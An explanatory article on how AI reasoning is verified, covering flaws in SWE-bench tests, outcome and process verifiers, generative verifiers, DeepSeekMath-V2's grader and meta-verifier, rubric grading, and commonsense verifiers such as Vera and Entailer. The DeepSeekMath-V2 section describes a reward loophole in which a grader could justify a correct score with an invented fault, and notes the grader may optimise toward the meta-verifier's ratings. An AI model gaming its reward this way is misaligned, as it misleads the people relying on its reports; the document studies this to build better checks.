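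A proof can cover every input, and some companies prove properties of their software. Amazon's cloud division, for example, verifies its authorisation language Cedar in Lean. But the specification has to be right. A specification for a sorting program has to require both that the output is in ascending order and that it contains the same items as the input. With only the first requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. For a larger program, such as a web browser, nobody has a complete specification.

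SWE-bench Verified shows how many errors ordinary tests can miss. It's a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an AI system has to fix a problem in a real software project, and tests are used to judge whether the fix, or patch, is correct. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for parts of the code that the existing tests never reached. They also generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks, many more than the 26 that an earlier audit, *UTBoost* (2025), had identified as having insufficient tests.

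Yu and colleagues then reran patches from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which dropped it to fifth place. If the new tests are right, only about 80% of the patches that passed the original tests were correct.

A test can also be too strict and reject a correct patch. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 where their new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, the fix that the project had adopted. They revised or removed those tests, but they may have missed some, in which case a few of the 2,184 rejected patches were correct.

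The benchmark's original tests have the same fault. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected working solutions. OpenAI picked these tasks because a model had trouble with them, so the percentages don't apply to the benchmark as a whole. But the 82 tasks with serious problems make up 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 tasks are flawless.

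Newer benchmarks have flaws too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that around 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. A revised version of that benchmark corrects 102 tasks, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that 75 of the corrections were for tests that were too narrow. Such tests might require an exact error message or an order of results that the task description never mentioned.

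The usual way to validate a set of tests is to check that it fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference patch. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, point out that tests can meet both requirements and still accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. For example, if a bug makes a program crash on empty files, a test that only checks for a crash will accept a patch that silently deletes those files. A test that compares the program's output with the reference patch's output, character by character, will reject a correct patch that words its warning differently. Lu and colleagues therefore assess tests by running them on real attempts at a fix, and have collected 82,579 patches from coding agents to do this. This method requires a way to determine which patches are correct without relying on the tests being assessed.

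### What answer keys miss

An answer key is a simpler kind of formal checker. Comparing the final answer with a stored one is about as easy to run and as strict as a check can be, but it doesn't test the steps that led to the answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which matches the key. The same method also turns 15/54 into 1/4, but the correct answer is 5/18. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a pupil who guesses without reading the question will be right about a quarter of the time.

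Asking more questions would expose the pupil who crosses out digits, since that method rarely works. It helps less when each problem is new and the reader wants the reasoning itself, as with a diagnosis or an argument for a policy. Checking answers also requires someone to know them in advance, which rules out open problems. Proof tasks have no final answer to compare, because the question already contains the conclusion.

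## How is a learned verifier built and trained?

Most learned verifiers start as language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To turn one into a verifier, researchers collect solutions and label each one as correct or incorrect. They then adjust the network to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the label. Designs developed since 2021 differ mainly in what is labeled and where the labels come from.

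### One label for the whole solution

The easiest labels to collect come from an answer key. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used them to build an outcome verifier, which gives one judgement on a whole solution. They commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems, and kept about 7,500 for training. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled a solution 1 if its final answer matched the key and 0 if it didn't. This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read them.

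Given a problem and a solution, the verifier outputs a score *r*, an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. If *y* is the label, the loss for one solution was (*r* − *y*)². Most later verifiers use cross-entropy instead:

$$L = -\,[\,y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,]$$

When the label is 1, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Cobbe and colleagues tried both and found the difference negligible.

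The verifier scored 100 sampled solutions to each new problem, and the solution with the highest score became the answer, a procedure known as best-of-N selection. With this procedure, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than a model about 30 times larger that gave a single answer to each problem.

Because the labels are based only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as correct. The verifier also stayed effective even when it was much smaller than the model writing the solutions, which made the researchers suspect that it often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of following the arguments closely.

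### A label for every step

A process verifier scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on human labels, using competition problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers read model-written solutions and marked each step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one route. Before starting, each labeller had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

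The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Since labelling was expensive, the researchers mostly picked solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation, labels on solutions picked this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions picked at random. But only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer, so PRM800K has relatively few examples of bad reasoning that reaches a right answer.

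During training, the network predicts a label at the end of each step as if the label were the next token, and the loss is the cross-entropy of those predictions. A solution's overall score is the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct. Four steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.81, and if one of them drops to 0.1, the score drops to 0.09.

Lightman and colleagues compared their verifiers on 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 sampled solutions to each. The process verifier selected a right answer for 72.9% of the questions and the outcome verifier for 63.8%, while a majority vote among the sampled answers was right for 61.3%. Because the two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, the difference in their labels may not explain the whole gap. The researchers therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, using the large process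 verifier instead of humans to label them, and those trained on step labels again did better. They think this is because a single label on a wrong solution doesn't show where the error is.

### Step labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with another language model, the completer. Given the problem and the solution up to a given step, the completer finishes the solution N times (eight in the paper's training data). The soft label for that step is the share of the N continuations that reach the answer in the key. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, summed over the steps.

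Suppose a square garden has sides of 5 metres, fencing costs £3 a metre, and delivery costs £10. Fencing the garden takes 20 metres, so the total cost with delivery is £70. Here is a wrong solution in four steps, with the labels each design would give it. The numbers of successful continuations are invented.

| Step | Outcome label | Human label | Continuations reaching £70 | Soft label | Hard label |
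|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The total is £10 plus the cost of the fencing. | 0 for the whole solution | positive | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2. The fence must be 5 × 5 = 25 metres long. | | negative | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 3. The fencing costs 25 × £3 = £75. | | none | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. The total is £75 + £10 = £85. | | none | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome label is right but doesn't locate the error. The human labeller finds it in step 2, which uses the garden's area instead of its perimeter. One continuation from step 2 happened to work out the perimeter, so the hard label marks step 2 as correct and places the first error in step 3. The soft label for step 2 is suitably low, but the one for step 1 is also below the maximum, even though step 1 is correct.

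If the sides are only 4 metres long, the area in square metres and the perimeter in metres are both 16, so the same bad reasoning reaches the right answer, £58. The outcome label becomes 1. The hard labels also become 1, because a continuation that starts from 16 metres can reach £58 without correcting anything, so someone has to read step 2 to catch the error.

Sampling more continuations can make hard labels worse. If each of *N* continuations reaches the right answer with probability *q*, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. For *q* = 0.1, that is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. These probabilities are the same for a wrong step that the completer repairs one time in ten and a correct step in a problem so hard that the completer succeeds one time in ten. The label reflects the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from that step, which isn't the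 same as the step's correctness. *SCAN* attributes the errors in sampled labels mainly to the completer's limitations, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues the solution.

Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found that 86% of the hard labels were right with four continuations per step. Accuracy fell with more continuations, apparently because more wrong steps were labeled correct. Their verifier was still better at selecting solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, whereas the test solutions came from weaker open models.

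Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the opposite when they tested whether verifiers could locate the first error in a solution. They used the ProcessBench benchmark, whose F1 score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless solutions.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers when selecting the best of 8 |
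|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model asked to judge each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses in the last column, but the differences are small, and a majority vote beats all three with 66.2%. Best-of-8 selection is scored only on final answers, so it favours verifiers that predict final answers well, which is what sampled labels train them to do. This probably explains much of the disagreement with *Math-Shepherd*, whose comparison was also a selection test. ProcessBench is the more relevant measure for verifying reasoning. Zhang and colleagues got better results from sampled labels by keeping only the solutions where those labels and a judging model placed the first error in the same location. About 40% of the data remained, and a verifier trained on it did about as well as one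 trained on all of the judging model's labels.

### Verifiers that write before they decide

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) give a language model a problem and a solution, have it write a check of each step, and then ask it whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token. They train the model with the ordinary next-token loss on example checks that end in the right verdict, so it needs no separate output for scores.

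In one example, a customer buys two streaming services at $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution takes 20% off $10 instead of $20 and gets $8. A conventional verifier gave it a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the bundle price itself, got $16, and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

Writing out its reasoning before scoring helps a verifier because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. The extra tokens let it redo a calculation in steps, writing down intermediate results and using them later, which it has little room to do if it scores immediately. The experiments support this explanation, since a version that answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning did about as well as a conventional verifier, and the clear gains came when it wrote first. After training on school arithmetic alone, the writing verifier raised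 the success rate of best-of-32 selection from 53.0% to 56.1% on college mathematics, though only from 90.6% to 91.1% on elementary mathematics.

Written checks can be wrong too, so Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 checks for each solution and averaged the probabilities of "Yes". One check found the error in a faulty algebra solution, but the average was still 0.438, so many of the other checks must have missed it.

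The example checks used for training also came from a language model. Keeping only those with the right verdict isn't enough, because a model that guesses will be right half the time, even if its reasoning is wrong. The researchers therefore gave the model a correct solution to compare with while it wrote the checks. This considerably improved the trained verifier, which has to work without a correct solution.

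### DeepSeekMath-V2: a grader, a check on the grader, and a prover

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended written verification to proofs, which have no final answer to look up. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

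The first model trained is a proof grader. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score *s′*. If its output has the required format, its reward is 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the mathematicians' score. For example, its reward is 0.5 if it gives a score of 1 to a proof the mathematicians scored 0.5. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward outputs more likely.

This reward has a loophole. A grader can give a flawed proof the right score, justify it with a fault that doesn't exist, and still earn full reward. To close it, mathematicians also rated the grader's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It judges whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. The grader's reward became a product:

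$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

An analysis with the right score but an invented fault now earns little reward. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. But the grader had been trained to get high ratings from this same meta-verifier, so the analyses may have improved less than the ratings did.

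The last model is the prover, which writes a proof followed by a critique and a score of its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the grader's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a mark for the critique. That mark depends on how close the prover's score is to the grader's and on the meta-verifier's rating of the critique. If the meta-verifier gives every critique full marks, the rewards are:

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
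|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover gets some reward for reporting that its proof has failed, but it always gets more for a better proof. It therefore does best by finding and fixing its errors before it submits.

As the prover improved, its remaining errors became harder for people to find, and labelling slowed down. The researchers gradually automated it:

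1. The grader writes several independent analyses of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a fault several times, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority of the assessments confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The researchers discard the other proofs or send them to experts.

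This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Using a lot of computation per problem, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Mathematicians marked both sets of proofs.

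### What changed in 2026

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) simplified the recipe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They kept most of the prover's reward but set the weight on self-critique to zero. They taught verification separately, by training a model to imitate 414,890 model-written examples. About 57% of these were analyses of proofs, and another 13% were checks on such analyses.

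The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. A separate panel of models, which graded the proofs after the competition, also scored the same problems about two points too high. The researchers concluded that the models miss the same errors.

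*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) keeps the meta-verifier but gives it experts' findings for comparison, so the verifier gets a higher reward when its analysis matches an expert's. Once trained, the verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. This is sensible because some checks miss subtle errors, though it makes false rejections more likely. The verifier's F1 score on held-out proofs was 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting.

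In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller, 4-billion-parameter prover and gave the grader a separate marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, applied them. One scheme awards 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. It also lists claims that earn nothing and caps certain incomplete proofs at 5 out of 7.

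### Rubrics for open-ended answers

Such a marking scheme is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Rubrics are most useful for questions that have many acceptable answers, such as requests for medical or legal advice. A language model reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use the formula from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations:

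$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of the criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

Negative weights are for things an answer shouldn't do. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a young child's fever, and the rubric is:

- +5: explains which symptoms need urgent care
- +3: asks how old the child is
- −4: recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children

An answer that meets the first and third criteria gets (5 − 4)/(5 + 3) = 1/8. If the grader overlooks the aspirin, the reward rises to 5/8. The maximum is 1, and an answer that only recommends aspirin gets −1/2.

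Adding up weights can produce strange rankings. An answer that meets all three criteria, and so recommends aspirin, gets 4/8, while one that only asks the child's age gets 3/8. A larger penalty would fix this case, but caps like those in *QED-Nano* are a more general solution, because points from other criteria can't raise the score above the cap.

Rubrics can be written by models or by experts, such as the doctors who wrote those for HealthBench. In either case, the writer has to foresee what will matter. If an answer invents a drug interaction and no criterion covers invented facts, the answer loses no points. Separate criteria can also miss a contradiction between two parts of an answer that each look fine alone. A broad criterion such as "is medically accurate" would cover more errors, but the grader would then have to work out whether the answer is accurate, which is most of the original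 problem.

Grading a narrow criterion is much easier. Plesner and colleagues had two rubric specialists check 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on HealthBench criteria, and neither found a mistake. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The specialists also reviewed only the verdicts, not whether the rubrics had the right criteria.

### When nobody can check the answer

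All of these designs need labels, which get scarcer as the reasoning moves further from school mathematics. If there is a reference answer in prose, a generative verifier can compare a new answer with it, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends this approach to subjects beyond mathematics and programming. Existing collections of questions and answers can also provide labels, as they did for Vera, a verifier of commonsense claims. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label the steps of prose proofs. For research mathematics, Yang and colleagues consider large-scale labelling by hand infeasible, and note that even experienced mathematicians can find a proof very hard to check.

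The remaining option is to let models label one another's work. *ScalePRM* (2025) samples many independent verifications of each step and combines them into a label, without using an answer key. But agreement may be lowest on the steps that need the most judgement. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions from them. The research team checked 50 of the system's runs by hand and agreed with 84% of the step labels. In an audit by step type, agreement was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deciding whether a thought adds useful information is partly subjective, so a verifier trained on these labels would learn to reproduce one model's judgements.

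Repeated checks help only if their errors differ. If each analysis of a flawed proof independently had an even chance of missing the flaw, the chance that all eight would miss it would be 1 in 256. But if the model never detects 5% of flaws, at least 5% of flawed proofs will get through, however many analyses it writes. The shared mistake on the two IMO problems suggests that some flaws are like this. People caught that mistake because the official graders knew how to solve the problems, which nobody does for an open conjecture.

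A "wrong" label is easier to trust than a "correct" one because it comes with a specific fault that a person or another model can examine. In the automatic labeling procedure of *DeepSeekMath-V2*, "correct" means only that no fault was confirmed. If the procedure uses experts at all, it sends them only the uncertain cases, and it labels apparently faultless proofs without human review. Experts with limited time should read some of those proofs too, because any flaw that every model misses will be in one of them.

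## Can a learned verifier judge commonsense claims?

Learned verifiers can judge many commonsense claims, such as that a wet towel is heavier than a dry one, or that you shouldn't phone a neighbour at three in the morning to chat. They do best on plain facts about the physical world. There are few alternatives, because logicians have spent decades trying to write common sense down as formal rules and have captured only small parts of it.

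### A conclusion that a new fact can overturn

O'Reilly's *Default Reasoning*, a chapter of a textbook on commonsense reasoning, gives the example of being told that Nathan went to sleep. You assume that he is at home, then drop the assumption when you learn that he was at a hotel. The assumption was sensible when you made it, and nothing you were told was false. Lean doesn't allow this kind of retraction, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added.

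Logicians began building systems that do allow it in the late 1970s. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, the rule about Nathan has three parts:

$$\frac{\text{Nathan went to sleep} \;:\; \text{Nathan is at home}}{\text{Nathan is at home}}$$

If you know the statement before the colon, and nothing you know rules out the statement after it, you may conclude the statement below the line. The rule no longer applies once you add that Nathan is at a hotel and that nobody can be at home and at a hotel at once. The rule didn't have to list this exception, which was an achievement. Similar ideas work in everyday software, such as the programming language Prolog, which uses closed-world reasoning.

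The difficulties begin when rules conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives a famous example. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. Default logic allows one set of conclusions in which he is a pacifist and another in which he isn't, with no grounds for choosing between them. A person would decide by looking at what Nixon did as president.

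Penguins raise a different problem. They are exceptional birds because they don't fly, and some of these logics treat an exceptional bird as exceptional in every way, so we can't use them to infer that penguins have wings. One proposed remedy is to withhold only the properties causally connected to flying. That seems right, but someone has to tell the system which properties those are.

There are computational problems too. Some sets of default rules have no consistent set of conclusions, and Reiter's definition gives no way to construct one where it exists, so you have to guess a set and then check it. John McCarthy's rival approach, circumscription, assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. It uses a logic that has no complete inference procedure, so no program can list everything that follows.

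In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus identified four areas of substantial progress by the mid-2010s: categories, time, the effects of actions, and whether one quantity rises or falls when another changes. For example, a program can work out that fewer foxes mean fewer rabbit deaths. The same methods can't explain why an American football rolls smoothly about its long axis but not end over end.

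Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, considered only the representation of time close to solved, and described the work as mostly theoretical. He lists 14 kinds of plausible inference and notes that no established theory relates them. In one, people infer that something is false because they would have heard about it otherwise. A formal system needs a rule for when this inference is reasonable. If you've never heard that you have a younger brother, you probably don't have one, but you shouldn't conclude that Mark Twain had no children just because you've never heard of any. He did have children, and it's easy not to know that.

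### Vague words and unwritten facts

Even a perfect theory of exceptions would need sharply defined terms, but the meanings of many everyday words depend on context. A heavy suitcase weighs far less than a light car, and a remark that is rude at a funeral may be fine in a pub. Fuzzy logic handles vague words by giving sentences degrees of truth, so "Joe is tall" might be 0.6 true if Joe is 5 feet 11. Davis reports that researchers either love or hate this approach, and that nobody has proposed a better theory of vague words. Someone still has to choose the degrees of truth, and the same height would need a different one among basketball players.

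Many of the necessary facts are also missing from books and websites, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, point out that text seldom mentions that penguins are black, while the idiom "black sheep" is common. Word counts would therefore be a poor guide to the colours of animals.

All this makes a good case for a neural network. It takes the claim as written, so nobody has to translate "heavy" into kilograms. It can give a graded score instead of a verdict, and it can lower that score when the text mentions a hotel, even if no one wrote a rule about hotels. But nobody can tell which exceptions it has learned, or which are missing, without testing it. Learning from text also doesn't solve the problem of unwritten facts, though a network can fill some gaps by generalising from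 related facts.

### Vera

Vera, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VERA*, built from a 5-billion-parameter language model, was an early general-purpose verifier of this kind. It reads one statement and outputs a score between 0 and 1, and it accepts the statement if the score is above 0.5. The statement has to meet five conditions:

- It is in natural language.
- It is a declarative sentence, not a question.
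- It makes sense without further context.
- It is objectively either correct or incorrect.
- Widely held common sense is enough to judge it. ("Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia" is out, because that is encyclopedic knowledge.)

These conditions exclude much of what makes common sense hard to formalise. For example, whether Nathan is at home depends on context, and whether a remark was rude may have no objective answer. New information could also overturn some statements, and Liu and colleagues leave those to future work.

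A program made about 7 million training statements from 19 sets of questions and two knowledge bases, which are large collections of short commonsense facts. It turned each multiple-choice question into a group of statements, one for each answer, of which exactly one was correct. A small language model supplied extra wrong answers for some questions. The knowledge bases contained only correct statements, so the program made incorrect ones by swapping in random subjects. Some of those will have been true by accident. For example, replacing "dogs" with "ferns" in "dogs need water" gives another true statement. Liu and colleagues therefore trained on the noisier knowledge-base statements first and on the questions afterwards.

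Training minimised a weighted sum of three losses. Suppose a group contains "people keep milk in a fridge", "people keep milk in a wardrobe" and "people keep milk in a kettle", and the network gives them raw values *z* of 2, 1 and −1 (invented numbers). The sigmoid function converts these into scores of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27.

The binary loss is the cross-entropy used to train most verifiers, applied to each statement separately. It is 0.13 for the fridge, 0.31 for the kettle and 1.31 for the wardrobe, which the network wrongly accepts. The multi-class loss compares the correct statement with the whole group:

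$$L_{\text{mc}} = -\log\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{-1}} \approx 0.35$$

Adding 5 to all three raw values would leave this loss unchanged, although the network would then accept all three statements with great confidence. The multi-class loss therefore trains the network to rank similar statements, and the binary loss teaches it where to put the threshold. The contrastive loss pulls the network's internal representations of correct statements together, does the same for incorrect statements, and pushes the two sets apart. Vera did worse without this loss, mostly on benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

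The trained network was overconfident, so Liu and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides every raw value by a constant *T* before turning it into a score. With *T* = 2, a raw value of 3 gives a score of 0.82 instead of 0.95. They chose *T* to make the scores match the observed frequencies as closely as possible, so that about 80% of statements scoring 0.8 would be correct. After scaling, the average mismatch on the benchmarks was at most 3 percentage points. Temperature scaling can't change a verdict, because dividing by *T* never moves a raw value across zero, which corresponds to a score of 0.5.

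| Model | Benchmarks seen in training | Unseen, similar tasks | Unseen, less similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 85.5% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Flan-T5, twice Vera's size | 79.5% | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4, early 2023 version | 72.4% | 77.4% | 70.3% |

For benchmarks in the "seen" column, Vera was trained on the training questions but not the test questions. GPT-4's results may be too low because the researchers couldn't read its raw probabilities. More importantly, 25 of the 29 benchmarks were multiple choice, where Vera only had to score the correct statement highest in its group. It could do that and still score three wrong statements above 0.5. These accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how often Vera accepts a false claim when judging it alone.

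In a smaller but more informative test, the researchers collected 27 commonsense errors by ChatGPT that people had posted online and wrote a corrected version of each. One error was the claim that a marble dropped into a bowl of mercury would sink because marbles are much less dense than mercury. Vera scored this claim 0.04 and the corrected version, in which the marble floats, 0.96.

Across all 54 statements, half of which were wrong, Vera caught 20 errors, missed seven, and rejected two correct statements. Its precision in detecting errors was therefore 91% and its recall 74%, with a false acceptance rate of 26% and a false rejection rate of 7%. The precision depends heavily on the share of statements that are wrong. If only one statement in 20 were wrong and both error rates stayed the same, about 34% of the statements Vera rejected would be errors.

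Vera gave a score of 0.86 to the claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse the next day, which is impossible because the moon must first travel halfway round its orbit. It gave 0.48 to the statement that this is impossible. The probabilities of a claim and its denial should add up to 1, but these scores add up to 1.34. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Vera performs poorly on negation and paraphrase.

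Cui and colleagues later gave Vera a finer task, ranking possible colours, shapes and materials of common objects by plausibility. On shapes, its rankings had a correlation of 0.30 with the reference rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model trained on captioned images, about a seventh of Vera's size, reached 0.48 with their method, which measures how much a sentence's meaning shifts when a detail is added. Photographs show properties such as colour even when nobody has written them down, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images because the method differed as well as the model.

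### A plausible statement and a valid step

The marble sentence uses "since" to draw a false conclusion, that the marble would sink, from a true premise, that marbles are less dense than mercury. Vera gives the whole sentence a single score, 0.04, which doesn't show which part is wrong. To check an argument, a verifier has to judge separately whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them.

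*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) describes a system that answers a question by writing premises that would support each possible answer. One network then scores each premise for truth and the step from premises to conclusion for validity, and the system multiplies the scores. Its training data included an argument that rabbits have six legs, with the premises that rabbits are animals and that animals have six legs. The step is valid because the conclusion would follow if both premises were true. With invented scores of 0.99 and 0.02 for the premises and 0.98 for the step, the argument would score about 0.02, and the individual scores would show that the second premise is the problem.

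Entailer adds an argument for a premise to the chain if the argument scores higher than the premise does on its own, and it stops when further argument wouldn't raise the score. A chain therefore ends in statements that the network rates as true but that nothing outside the network has confirmed. Tafjord and colleagues note that their "proofs" lack the guarantees of formal ones.

In one example, Entailer has to choose whether a telescope can be made with a straw, glass, a candle or a mailing tube. It picks the mailing tube, because a telescope is made of a tube for observing and a mailing tube is a kind of tube. Both premises are reasonable, but a straw is also a kind of tube, so the same argument supports the straw equally well. The error is in the inference from the premises to the answer, and the validity score did not filter it out.

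*Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) describes NLProofS, a system that judges only the steps of a proof. The user provides the facts, and the system treats them as true. One model proposes steps towards a given conclusion, and a separate verifier scores each one. The verifier is needed because a model that knows the desired conclusion tends to jump to it with steps that don't follow. The system searches for the proof whose weakest step scores highest. A proof with ten steps at 0.95 each therefore scores 0.95, whereas multiplying the step scores would give 0.60. The weakest-step rule doesn't penalise length, although every extra step is another chance to be wrong.

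EntailmentBank is a set of science arguments written by experts. In the test that mixes in irrelevant facts, 33.3% of proofs were correct, up from the previous best of 27.7%, but about two-thirds were still wrong.

The NLProofS verifier's design also limits its use for defeasible reasoning, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion. The verifier takes as input only a step's conclusion and the premises the step cites. If the supplied facts include both "Nathan went to sleep" and "Nathan was staying at a hotel", a step that cites only the first and concludes that he is at home gets the same score as it would without the second. Davis makes the same point about formal logics: if a proof's validity depends only on the premises it cites, adding other facts can never invalidate it. Replacing the rules with a neural network doesn't change this. To account for the hotel, the verifier would need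 as input everything known about Nathan, including facts the argument leaves out.

### Whose common sense is it?

A verifier trained on labels learns to reproduce them. If the labels record a few annotators' opinions, high accuracy shows only that the verifier agrees with those annotators. This would matter little if people mostly agreed about common sense.

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tested how widely people share commonsense beliefs, using 2,046 people and 4,407 statements. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most people would. *Commonsensicality*, an article from their laboratory, CSSLab, explains that they then looked for groups of people who all accepted the same set of claims, using a model to predict people's answers about statements they hadn't seen. Most such groups contained either few people or few claims. Agreement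 was highest on plain factual statements about the physical world. Race and political leaning made surprisingly little difference, so training a separate verifier for each political camp probably wouldn't help much.

Twelve of the 21 people who rated the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. A verifier predicting the answer of a randomly chosen person from that group can do no better than guess "agrees", which is right 57% of the time. Training cannot improve on that, because the remaining 43% reflects disagreement among the raters rather than verifier error.

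Benchmark labels often hide this sort of split. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to judge 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, most of them on social or moral matters. On average, people's answers matched the official label 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions, 68% for questions about social situations, and 45% for deciding whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would give 50%. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is officially labelled "unsupportive", but participants rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

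These are individual answers, so they don't show that 30% of the labels are wrong. A label that seven people in ten agree with is still the majority view. But a verifier that scored 95% on the supportiveness labels would reproduce the judgement of whoever wrote them, and most other people would often disagree with it.

Researchers sometimes remove disputed items. For Entailer, at least three crowdworkers judged each of 3,673 steps, and three more judged any step that had no majority. The final training set has 3,391 steps, so about 8% still had no majority and were dropped. This makes the labels cleaner, but the network isn't trained on cases where the right output might be a score near 0.5.

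*LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) instead defines a correct answer by agreement. Under its guidelines, annotators assess typical human judgement rather than theoretical possibility, and consider what an average adult could be expected to know. This at least makes clear what the labels mean. However, annotators saw each answer with a label that a program had already assigned, and the label stood unless they disputed it, which may have nudged them towards agreeing.

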